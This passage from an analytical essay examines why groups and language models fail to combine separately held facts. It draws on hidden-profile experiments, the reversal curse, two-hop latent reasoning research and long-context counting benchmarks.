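Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups combine what their members know in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When every student read the full descriptions, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate.

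In another version, each student saw all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group still had all eight good points, but the best candidate looked worse to each student than a rival did. This is a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Only 24 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. Most groups settled on whoever most members had preferred before the discussion.

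Stasser and Titus explain part of this failure with simple probability. If each of *n* people who know a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the four students has a 30 per cent chance (*p*) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 per cent of the time. The problem is worse because people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour, so a student who knows two good points about a candidate who seems weak has little reason to bring them up.

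The result held up when Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the facts known to only one member made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups talked face to face or through computers.

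These experiments are hard on groups in some ways. The researchers arranged the facts so that first impressions would be wrong, which may seldom happen to a real committee. A real committee can also keep files and meet again. But the candidate task is easy in another way, because the students only had to count good and bad points. Each fact was therefore useful by itself, unlike what the two doctors knew about conditions A and B.

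The students could uncover the hidden profile simply by each writing down everything they knew about the candidates and passing the lists round. Hospitals and aircraft crews use checklists and shared records for similar reasons. Written lists work for groups that know which decision they are making and roughly which facts bear on it, but they help much less when groups, like the fish-oil and Raynaud's researchers, have no reason to compare lists.

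### The cost of specialising

Benjamin Jones, an economist, argues that this separation between specialists is growing. As knowledge accumulates, anyone who wants to add to it has more to learn first. They can either train for longer or learn a narrower area, in which case they need to work with people who know the rest. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones looked for these effects in records of US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and teams grew by about 17 per cent. Inventors also became less likely to switch technical fields between patents.

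Jones's theory predicts all three trends: larger teams, later first patents and fewer changes of field. Other causes may have contributed to the larger teams. For example, cheap travel and email make them easier to run, and companies may have become more willing to list junior staff as inventors. But those causes don't explain the other two trends well.

The same records are evidence against the strong form of premise 2, that people cannot combine this much information. In every team patent, people combined what they separately knew, or at least tried to. "Cannot" is accurate for one person working unaided with five unfamiliar variables, or for one person trying to read 3.3 million papers. For groups, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they combine facts slowly and miss many combinations they could have found.

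A group can miss more connections between fields when it divides its work more finely, since ten specialities form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Hiring more specialists gets more papers read, but connecting any two fields takes someone who knows both, or a reason for a specialist in one to talk to a stranger in the other.

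## Why a model that has learned many facts does not connect them all

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why language models, which had memorised almost the whole written record of human knowledge, hadn't made a single discovery by connecting two parts of it. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. His question bears on premise 3, the claim that AI systems can bring enough facts together. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reprints the question with a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections, and "we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 Tabarrok was less sure, and Patel had still received no good answer.

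Nobody can check Patel's comparison, because no person has ever memorised so much. But as late as June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* could point to no case of a language model turning its training data into a new conceptual discovery. The essay's standard was August Kekulé's daydream of a snake eating its own tail, which led him to the ring structure of benzene. Researchers have since reported discoveries by AI systems, so the puzzle in its original form applies to the years 2023 to 2025. The proposed explanations still matter because they concern how models store and use what they learn.

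In early 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the way developers train and test models in *The Einstein AI model*. By his own account, Wolf had been a top student and then a mediocre researcher, able to predict the questions a professor would set but rarely to think of a new one. He argued that language models have the same weakness. Developers test them on questions with known answers, so the models become good at filling in gaps between things people already know. Nothing pushes them to produce new questions or to challenge their training data, as Copernicus challenged almost everything written about the motion of the sun.

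Wolf's point about asking questions may explain why a model would miss a cure of the kind Patel described. A model that only responds to prompts won't check whether two findings are related unless someone prompts it to. A reluctance to doubt can't explain the missed cure, because the link between fish oil and Raynaud's contradicted no textbook.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can fail to recall even a single fact when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts about imaginary celebrities, wrote each one in 30 different wordings and trained GPT-3 on them. One fact was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training sentences gave the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description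 from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, it could supply the description from the name half the time, but it never supplied the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

Something similar seems to happen with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify him from her name. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and training to protect people's privacy may have made it decline some questions. But Berglund and colleagues found the same imbalance in Llama models that had no such privacy training.

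The fish-oil case shows why the direction matters. A model that has read "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" may be able to say what fish oil does. Someone who starts from Raynaud's needs to know what lowers blood viscosity, which is the same fact in reverse. Different authors will write a famous fact in both orders, but an obscure finding may appear in only one. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training on the entire internet would leave the problem in place, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

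One remedy is to train the model on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improves its performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. So the weakness comes from a particular way of training and isn't a general limit on neural networks. Berglund and colleagues also report that GPT-4 can reverse a statement perfectly well when the statement is in its prompt.

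### Why two learned facts may not combine

Joining two facts adds a further difficulty. The answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" depends on John Lennon, whom the question doesn't mention. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two linked facts to answer, and they call Lennon the bridge.

A language model is a stack of layers, and to produce each token it runs the text through the stack once, from bottom to top. To answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, it must do everything in that one pass:

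1. Lower layers work out that the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon.
2. They pass this result upwards as a set of numbers, since the model hasn't written the name anywhere.
3. Higher layers use those numbers to look up Lennon's spouse.
4. The top layers turn the result into words.

A chain of thought makes connecting facts much easier. Once the model has written "the performer is John Lennon", the next pass starts from the first layer with Lennon's name already in the text, so the model only has to recall one fact about him.

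Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. They trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. A two-hop question requires both facts, such as in which city Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such chains, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts, and another 243 chains were kept for the test. The models had learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city at once.

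One possible cause is that the layers hold the facts in the wrong order. If layer 20 supplies the bridge but layer 10 holds the fact about it, the model finds the bridge too late to use that fact. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only problem, accuracy should be near 50 per cent. They also forced the right order by training the first fact of each chain into the lower layers and the second into higher ones, and the model still failed. They suspected that training had taught it to produce "Hay" as an answer, in a form that higher layers couldn't use to look up the next fact.

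The best evidence for this is in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi taught models with 7 to 8 billion weights that, for instance, a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who is head of state of that person's country. After ordinary training, the models got about 30 per cent of such questions right, and many of their wrong answers were the intermediate answer ("Japan"). Shi then replaced the numbers inside the model at the words for the person's country with those the original model forms when it reads "This is about Japan." In one model, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from less than 30 per cent to about 55 per cent. The model could already do the second lookup, but it had been starting from the wrong numbers.

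A training method that writes new facts in this more usable form raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent across three models. The same models combined facts from their original training only 51 to 54 per cent of the time, so the problem is not limited to newly taught facts.

Knowing a fact also seems to be different from being able to use it as a step in reasoning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step in a different question during training. If that fact had only appeared on its own, the model stayed close to chance. In both cases, the lower layers correctly found the bridge,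 the item that links the two facts. But when the model was trained on a fact by itself, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into output, not to look anything up.

If large models behave the same way, they are worst at using the findings that nobody has built on yet, which is where one would hope to find an unnoticed connection.

### Running the same layers twice

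An obvious fix is to send the text through the layers again, so that a bridge found late in one pass is available at the start of the next. Models that do this are called looped models. Zhang and colleagues got their small model to answer every type of two-hop question by using the same four layers for both the bottom and top halves of the stack.

Zhang and Chen (2026) got worse results in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. On their artificial data, both ordinary and looped models answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then designed Baton, a family of looped models that feeds the bridge into the second pass in the same form as an ordinary word. Two of its three versions were nearly perfect when trained only to predict answers. But real language models are trained to predict every token, and when Baton was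 trained that way, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

Looped models trained on ordinary text provide some encouraging evidence. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026), accuracy on two-hop questions rose between the first and third passes from 58 to 94 per cent in one model and from 65 to 99.5 per cent in a larger one. But the prompt supplied the facts, so the result doesn't show that looping helps a model combine facts stored in its weights.

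### Conclusions that no document states

Models can sometimes connect evidence from many separate training documents without writing out their reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, each giving the distance between a known city and a place labelled only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. A single distance leaves a circle of possible places, so identifying the city takes several. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, with none of the distances in the prompt.

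In another task, the models had to learn the values of hidden variables, each either 0 or 1, from statements of whether the sum of several of them was odd or even. This is the exclusive-or problem again, because a statement about three variables reveals nothing about any one of them. In this task and three others, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than chance, but the results were unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions it had to infer, and it did worse than the larger GPT-4.

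A likely reason that a model finds Paris but fails to connect Russ with Showing is that finding Paris makes the training text easier to predict. Once the model has placed City 50337 on the map, it can predict every distance better. Connecting Russ to Showing doesn't help it predict any sentence about Russ and Hay, so training never rewards the connection. Consistent with this explanation, Balesni and colleagues found that their models could combine the two facts when both appeared in the same training document, where Russ's name helps to predict the city.

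They also had some success when only one fact was new. For example, models that had learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. They got about 20 per cent of such questions right, compared with about 65 per cent when asked directly about the real-world fact. Models can therefore combine facts from separate sources, but training may do little to encourage this when the sources never refer to each other, as with the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's.

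Recent models are better at this but still far from reliable. Redwood Research tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (radon, because he died at 86). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, which was still better than the newer Opus 4.5.

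*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on combining facts they had already recalled correctly one at a time, so missing knowledge can't explain their failures. Without written reasoning, three large open models combined two facts from memory 37 to 64 per cent of the time, and four facts at most 12 per cent of the time. When the prompt contained the two facts, the models combined them correctly every time. Training on a lot of text doesn't automatically produce that ability. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) found that models fresh from training on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat guessing on even a very simple question that required combining two facts from a short passage.

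All of these tests stop models from writing out intermediate steps, which they normally do. A model that can write "Tesla died at 86" needs only one more fact, that radon is element 86, to reach the answer. Models' difficulty combining facts without writing them down helps explain why they don't make connections as they learn, or mention them while answering a question about something else. It doesn't explain why a model would miss a connection when it is searching for one. But even a model that can write out its steps must consider Raynaud's and fish oil together before it can find the link, and without a hint it has a vast number of other pairs to consider.

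### The cost of considering every pair

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, suggests having models prompt themselves. It notes that people go on thinking when they have nothing particular to do, and sometimes make a connection with something they haven't thought about for years. A language model does nothing between prompts. Its weights also stay fixed after training, and Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories.

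His proposed "daydreaming loop" runs in the background. It picks two concepts at random from a store and asks a model to find a non-obvious link between them. A second model scores the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Links that score well go into the store, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts. The scheme relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce.

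Gwern expects searching for useful combinations of facts to be expensive because almost all combinations are useless. Reasoning from the human brain, he guesses that the search might cost up to 20 times as much as the model's ordinary work, although he suggests a hundredfold increase in the same passage. Neither figure is based on a measurement. He doubts that many users would pay so much for an occasional insight.

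Gwern limits the loop to pairs of concepts because, if any two of three concepts make an interesting combination, the loop can store that combination and add the third later. He thinks triples with no interesting pair inside them may be too rare to matter. But no pair of conditions is interesting in the case of the drug that works only in patients with an odd number of five conditions, so nothing would lead the loop, or a doctor, to start building up to all five.

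Even for pairs, the numbers are daunting. A million findings form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, or 500 billion. Suppose that one pair in ten million is valuable. There would then be 50,000 valuable connections to find, which would be an enormous prize. Suppose also that the critic recognises every one of them and wrongly accepts just 1 per cent of the rest. If *v* is the share of pairs that are valuable and *e* is the share of worthless pairs that the critic accepts, the share of accepted links that are real is approximately

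*v* / (*v* + *e*)

If *v* is one in ten million and *e* is one in a hundred, only about one in 100,000 accepted links is real, and the other 5 billion are false. If the loop stored them all, they would outnumber the original million findings by 5,000 to one, and later rounds would almost always combine false links with other false links.

Generating the links might be affordable for a large company. At 1,000 tokens a pair and a dollar per million tokens, it would cost about $500 million. But if people had to check every accepted link and spent ten minutes on each, the checking would take more than 400,000 years of full-time work.

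A second critic would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two independent critics, each wrongly accepting 1 per cent of false links, would raise the share of real links to about one in 1,000. But two models that learned from much the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the second opinion helps much less than it seems to, as when averaging sources that share an error.

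Searches through tables of data have the same problem, even without a language model. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 unrelated measurements for each patient and tests every pair for a correlation, using a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand. There are 499,500 pairs, so the test will flag about 500 by chance. With 10,000 measurements per patient, it will flag about 50,000. Data from more patients makes it easier to tell real correlations from accidental ones, but each new measurement adds more pairs that can correlate by chance.

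Some patterns are certain to appear whatever the data are about. However you label nine consecutive days as rainy or dry, three evenly spaced days will have the same label. Bartel van der Waerden proved that long enough records must contain longer runs of evenly spaced matches. A program that searches a large enough database for such patterns will therefore find them, and they may reveal nothing about the weather.

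### Narrowing the search

A defender of the claim can reply that sensible researchers don't try pairs at random. Someone looking for a treatment for Raynaud's would start with what is abnormal in the patients' blood and look for things that change it. Suppose a filter like this keeps two findings only if they share an intermediate, such as blood viscosity, and that it rejects all but one pair in 10,000 but keeps half of the valuable ones. The table shows the results of adding this filter to the same critic and to one that makes a hundredth as many false acceptances. The checking times again assume ten minutes per link and 2,000 working hours a year.

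| Pairs considered | Worthless pairs the critic accepts | Links accepted | Share that are real | Years of work to check them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 500 billion | 1% | 5 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 417,000 |
| All 500 billion | 0.01% | 50 million | 1 in 1,000 | 4,200 |
| Filtered, 50 million | 1% | 525,000 | 1 in 21 | 44 |
| Filtered, 50 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 5 in 6 | 2.5 |

In this invented example, the result depends heavily on the filter. With it, even the poor critic leaves no more checking than one research institute could do in a year. But the filter also removes half of the discoveries, and it could remove more. Gwern worries that the most valuable links may be between concepts that seem least related, which are the ones a filter is most likely to remove.

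Analogy is a way to reach distant fields without trying everything in them. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked three models to solve research problems, mostly in biomedicine. When simply asked for solutions, the models kept repeating the same few ideas. In 150 attempts at a problem, they drew on only seven or eight fields, and telling them to look in other fields barely helped.

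Shen and colleagues then had the models describe how the parts of each problem relate and find another field with the same relationships. Locating the source of an electrical signal in the brain, for example, resembles locating an earthquake, because in both cases waves travel from a hidden source through uneven material to sensors on the outside. Seismologists already have good methods for this, and the model proposed one of them.

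With analogies, the models drew on about three and a half times as many fields. An AI judge rated 50 to 69 per cent of their solutions novel, compared with less than 10 per cent when the models were simply asked for solutions. Human reviewers considered about two-thirds of the analogy-based solutions reasonable. Shen and colleagues also applied such solutions to four biomedical problems and report improvements on all four, including the best results so far on two datasets about short strands of DNA and RNA. These four successes are good evidence that a model can search distant fields without going through every pair, though they don't establish how often such solutions work.

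Another advantage of the four problems was that a computer could test the solutions on existing data. Mathematics is better still because, according to the RAND essay, a program can check every step of a formal proof and reject false results before a person reads them. The essay adds that it isn't very hard to derive something new and correct by linking a few known facts. The hard part is finding a result that matters, and a proof checker can't help with that.

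Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker, so even in the best row of the table, where five in six links are real, researchers would have to try 30,000 treatments on patients.

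## Combining evidence from long documents and many sources

Models that struggle to combine two facts from memory do much better when both facts are in the prompt. In the tests by Detkov and colleagues, they then succeeded every time. But a prompt with two facts is an easy case. Premise 3, the claim that AI systems can bring enough facts together, is about long reports and large collections of files, where the facts to be combined are surrounded by many thousands of others.

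### How attention combines text

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Suppose the context window holds a paper on Raynaud's followed by a paper on fish oil, and the model is processing the word "viscosity" in the second paper. An attention layer works as follows:

1. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value.
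2. It compares the query for "viscosity" with the key of each token so far, which gives each of those tokens a score. The word "viscosity" in the Raynaud's paper might get a high one.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer.

The model's representation of "viscosity" in the fish-oil paper now contains some information about Raynaud's, which later layers can use. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its weight is

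exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Because the weights add up to one, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose that one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of the *n* − 1 others. Its weight is then

*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1)

| Tokens in the window | Weight of the relevant token | Lead it would need for a weight of 96% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 12.3 |
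| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.9 |

With a million tokens, 98 per cent of what the layer passes on comes from irrelevant text. A larger lead can avoid this. The last column shows that a thousand times more text requires a lead of about 17 points instead of 10. Training can produce larger leads, and a model has many layers, each with several separate sets of attention weights. But the calculation assumes that every other token is equally irrelevant. A real collection of medical papers might mention blood viscosity hundreds of times, and each mention would take some of the weight.

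Spreading attention thinly can't be the only problem with long prompts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the evidence and the question in ordinary test problems. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy on the problems was 24 per cent lower. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank spaces, and even when the researchers gave the filler an attention weight of zero, so that it couldn't dilute the model's attention. Accuracy may fall because training texts rarely require a model to connect things that are so far apart.

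The larger models in the study mostly did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 or less on the other three tasks, while Gemini's mathematics score improved. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems but 6 or less on each of the other tasks. All of these models are now old. Du and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy, in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence and then answers from the copy. This raised GPT-4o's already high score on a separate long-text test by up to 4 per cent.

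### Pairs are easier than triples

Attention compares tokens two at a time, so some ways of combining information need a much larger layer than others. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved this in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, using lists of whole numbers. In the easier problem, a single attention layer must determine for each number whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of some fixed value. The layer barely has to grow to do this for very long lists.

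The harder problem is the same, except that three numbers, instead of two, must add up to the multiple. The size of the layer must then grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. Size here means the number of sets of attention weights, multiplied by the length of the lists of numbers they use and the precision of each entry. The proof shows that if a small layer could find such triples, two parties could use it to check whether their lists share an item while exchanging very little information. No method can do this for the checking problem, which is called set disjointness.

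This result applies to one layer, and real models have dozens. A model can also write out intermediate steps, such as the sum of two numbers, and then look for the third. But 100,000 numbers form about 5 billion pairs, so the model needs some basis for choosing which pairs to try. A doctor has the same difficulty with the drug that depends on five conditions. Sanford and colleagues think such triples are probably rare in practice, and they show that some natural variants of the problem are easy for attention.

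### Linking facts in long documents

The best results so far are on questions that require linking two facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, placed two related facts at random points in a long list of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both. For example, one fact might connect a company to a product and the other might be a detail about that company. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 per cent of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93 to 100 per cent correctly at lengths up to 700,000 characters.

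A million characters is roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, about the length of two or three novels. These models can evidently link two facts across that much text, but Banerjee and colleagues tested only ten pairs of facts and made the task easy by using filler that nobody would confuse with them. They also tried 50 questions about real news, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. Those prompts were only about a quarter as long, but the scores fell to between 78 and 86 per cent. So the content of the surrounding text seems to matter more than its length.

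Some questions that seem to require two passages need only one, because the model has already learned the other fact. In one of the tests, models were asked which character couldn't eat brandade, and a sentence hidden in the text said that a character called Stuart had been vegan for years. A model that has learned that brandade contains fish needs only that sentence. In a version where a second sentence supplied the general knowledge, Sonnet 4.5 cited the first sentence 65 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent. When the second sentence contradicted what the model had learned, so that it had to rely on the text, most models did worse, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still gave mostly correct answers.

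*XL-DocBench* (2026), a test from researchers at Wuhan University and Microsoft, comes closest to measuring information integration as defined here. The researchers had a model write questions that drew on several sections of a long professional document, such as an annual report or a clinical guideline. They then removed each section in turn and kept a question only if a model judged it unanswerable after every removal. The filter was imperfect, and human experts later found that 27 per cent of the final questions needed evidence from only one page.

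On these questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 37 per cent when they read the text directly. The researchers had removed the easier questions, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the models would fail on ordinary work. No system scored above 37 per cent on questions that require keeping track of a whole set, such as which items appear in one list but not another. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 43 per cent of the questions that required more than one document and 37 per cent of the rest, so using several documents was not an obstacle in itself.

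More recent models also have a lot of room for improvement. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, describe a set of tasks that pair professional PDFs with questions experts wrote from their own recent work. About 71 per cent of the tasks need two or more linked steps. One requires using a serial number to find the right wiring diagram and then tracing a wire across it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 38.5 per cent of tasks on its first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 26.4 per cent.

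These scores make the work look worse than it is, because an answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. On a separate set of 100 tasks from the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 83 per cent of the checklist items on average, but satisfied every item on only 31 per cent of tasks. Many of the tasks also depend on reading charts and drawings, which is a different skill from combining facts. Mehta and colleagues at the training-data company Surge AI raised an open model's pass rate on the 100 tasks from 11 to 24.5 per cent by training it on 1,465 other tasks from the collection.

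### Counting across a whole text

Aggregation is often harder than integration for language models, though it should be easier, since each item contributes separately and the model only has to add them up. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with short items such as text messages, each with a date and a user number. The questions included whether spam was more common than ordinary messages, and which kind of message a particular user sent most. They chose items that were easy to classify one at a time.

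*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models on a wider range of tasks, using real documents in English and Chinese. The leading models averaged above 80 out of 100 at finding passages and putting events in order, but about 58 at grouping and counting. These tasks are scored differently, so the gap is only a rough guide. Scores were also 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that depended on the whole document than on tasks that depended on one part of it.

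*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about whole collections of documents, such as how many companies in a set of financial reports raised more cash from financing than from their operations.

The table shows how scores change with length on four of these tests. The first row is the test with invented facts.

| Task | Model | Score on shorter text | Score on longer text |
|---|---|---:|---:|
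| Linking two facts | GPT-5 | at least 98% (10,000 characters) | at least 98% (1 million characters) |
| Mixed tasks on real documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 (8,000 tokens) | 72 (256,000 tokens) |
| Counting short items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% (8,000 tokens) | 25% (128,000 tokens) |
| Counting short items | GPT-5 | 86% (8,000 tokens) | 46% (128,000 tokens) |
| Counting short items | Gemini 3 Pro | 91% (8,000 tokens) | 62% (128,000 tokens) |
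| Comparing figures across reports | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% (128,000 tokens) | 51% (1 million tokens) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance barely declined on the mixed tasks but collapsed on counting, so the length a model can handle depends on the task. One reason counting is hard is that attention divides a fixed total weight among the messages. If 2,000 messages matter equally, each can have at most 0.05 per cent of the weight. The average might show roughly what share of the messages are spam, but one more spam message would hardly change it. To get an exact count, the model has to go through the messages and keep a tally.

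Many models tried to do that and ran out of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro left 64 per cent of the questions unanswered at 256,000 tokens because it used up its reasoning allowance first. Others declined questions without trying them. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent at that length, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5, although it was right slightly more often when it answered. Bertsch and colleagues also gave models the correct label for every item, which raised scores by only 1 to 11 points. The models could judge individual messages well but couldn't reliably find and count all the relevant ones.

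The scoring makes some of these failures look worse than they are. A count that is off by one earns 75 per cent of the marks, and each further unit of error removes a quarter of what remains. A count of 510 spam messages when there were 500 would get 6 per cent, although it would be good enough for most purposes.

To get correct answers to their own questions, Lu and colleagues had three models extract the same set of figures from every document in some of the collections, and kept a figure only if most of the extractions agreed. They put the results in one large table and answered the questions with database queries. Human checkers agreed with at least 94 per cent of a sample of the extracted records, and a second check found that the models had been right in every case of disagreement. Models could therefore read the documents accurately one at a time, even though Gemini got only half the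 answers right when it had to read a million tokens and answer immediately. But the researchers had to know in advance which figures to extract.

### Reading in pieces

An agent can divide up the reading in a similar way. The simplest method is to search for relevant passages and read only those, but this often fails when a question needs several facts. When Banerjee and colleagues took the ten passages that best matched each question from 609 news articles, the passages included at least one necessary fact for 82 per cent of questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19 per cent. The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and the second fact in a chain may not resemble it at all.

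Another method is to read everything in sections and keep notes of a fixed size. Lu and colleagues compared this method with search, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on collections of up to 10 million tokens. At that size, the note-taking system answered 11 per cent of questions correctly and the search system 1 per cent. When the text fit in the context window, Gemini did better by reading all of it directly.

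Agents that write programs have done better at counting. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, tested one such agent on 199 of the counting questions, with texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The agent writes a program that splits the text and starts many other agents, each of which reads a small part and saves its result to a file. Those agents can start more agents in the same way. The program then combines the results. The table compares this method with three other ways of using GPT-5.

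| How GPT-5 read the text | Score |
|---|---:|
| All at once | 59% |
| By calling itself on parts of the text, without tools | 64% |
| As a single coding agent, which mostly searched for patterns of characters | 72% |
| As an agent that starts other agents through a program | 81% |

The last method scored 90 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty with counting comes from reading everything in one pass. However, Lumer and colleagues took the first three scores from another group's paper and didn't measure the cost of their own method. They report gains at all lengths, but they compared their score at each length with the single coding agent's overall average of 72 per cent. Their GPT-5 system scored between 53 and 67 per cent from 1 million to 4 million tokens, on about 15 questions at each length.

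Dividing up a text works well for counting because each part can be counted separately, but it can fail completely when facts are useful only together. Suppose an agent divides 4 million tokens into 40 equal parts. Two related facts at random positions then have a 1 in 40 chance of being in the same part. If they are in different parts, neither reader sees anything remarkable, and short summaries of the parts will probably omit both facts. The students in the hidden-profile experiments similarly failed to mention facts that seemed unimportant on their own.

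The agent could instead read every pair of parts together. That would take 780 readings of 200,000 tokens each, or 156 million tokens in total. At a dollar per million tokens, it would cost about $156, which is cheap for an important question. But a year's output of 3.3 million scientific papers is about 22 billion tokens, and reading every pair of parts would cost nearly $5 billion. Even then, the model would still have to identify each connection when it read the two relevant parts together.

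A specific question greatly reduces the work. An agent that starts from Raynaud's can use what it finds at each step to decide what to look for next, so the two facts never have to be in the same part. Agents are therefore much better suited to following a chain from a known starting point than to finding connections nobody has asked about.

AI systems also make more mistakes as the material grows. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents office tasks such as collecting exam times from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and increased the material from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The share of tasks completed fell from 96 to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 72 to 21 per cent for GPT-5.2.

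The success rate can fall this steeply even if the agent handles each piece of information as well as before, because a task counts as complete only if everything is right. If 32 times as much material means 32 times as many chances to make the same kind of mistake, a success rate of 96 per cent drops to 0.96³², or 27 per cent. Claude's actual result was lower, partly because it can read only 200,000 tokens at once and so lost some of the material. Zeng and colleagues also found that most agents stopped increasing their use of tools beyond about 96,000 tokens, so they left more of the material unread as the amount grew. Clearing old search results from the context window and letting agents process data with programs both helped.

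### Missing comparisons

None of these papers reports results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and most of the models they tested are at least two generations behind. Scores can change quickly between versions, and newer models don't always do better. On the counting test at 128,000 tokens, scores rose from 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 46 per cent for GPT-5 to 23 per cent for GPT-5.2. Until someone runs the tests on current models, the low scores show which tasks were hard for models in 2025 and early 2026, not what AI systems can't do now.

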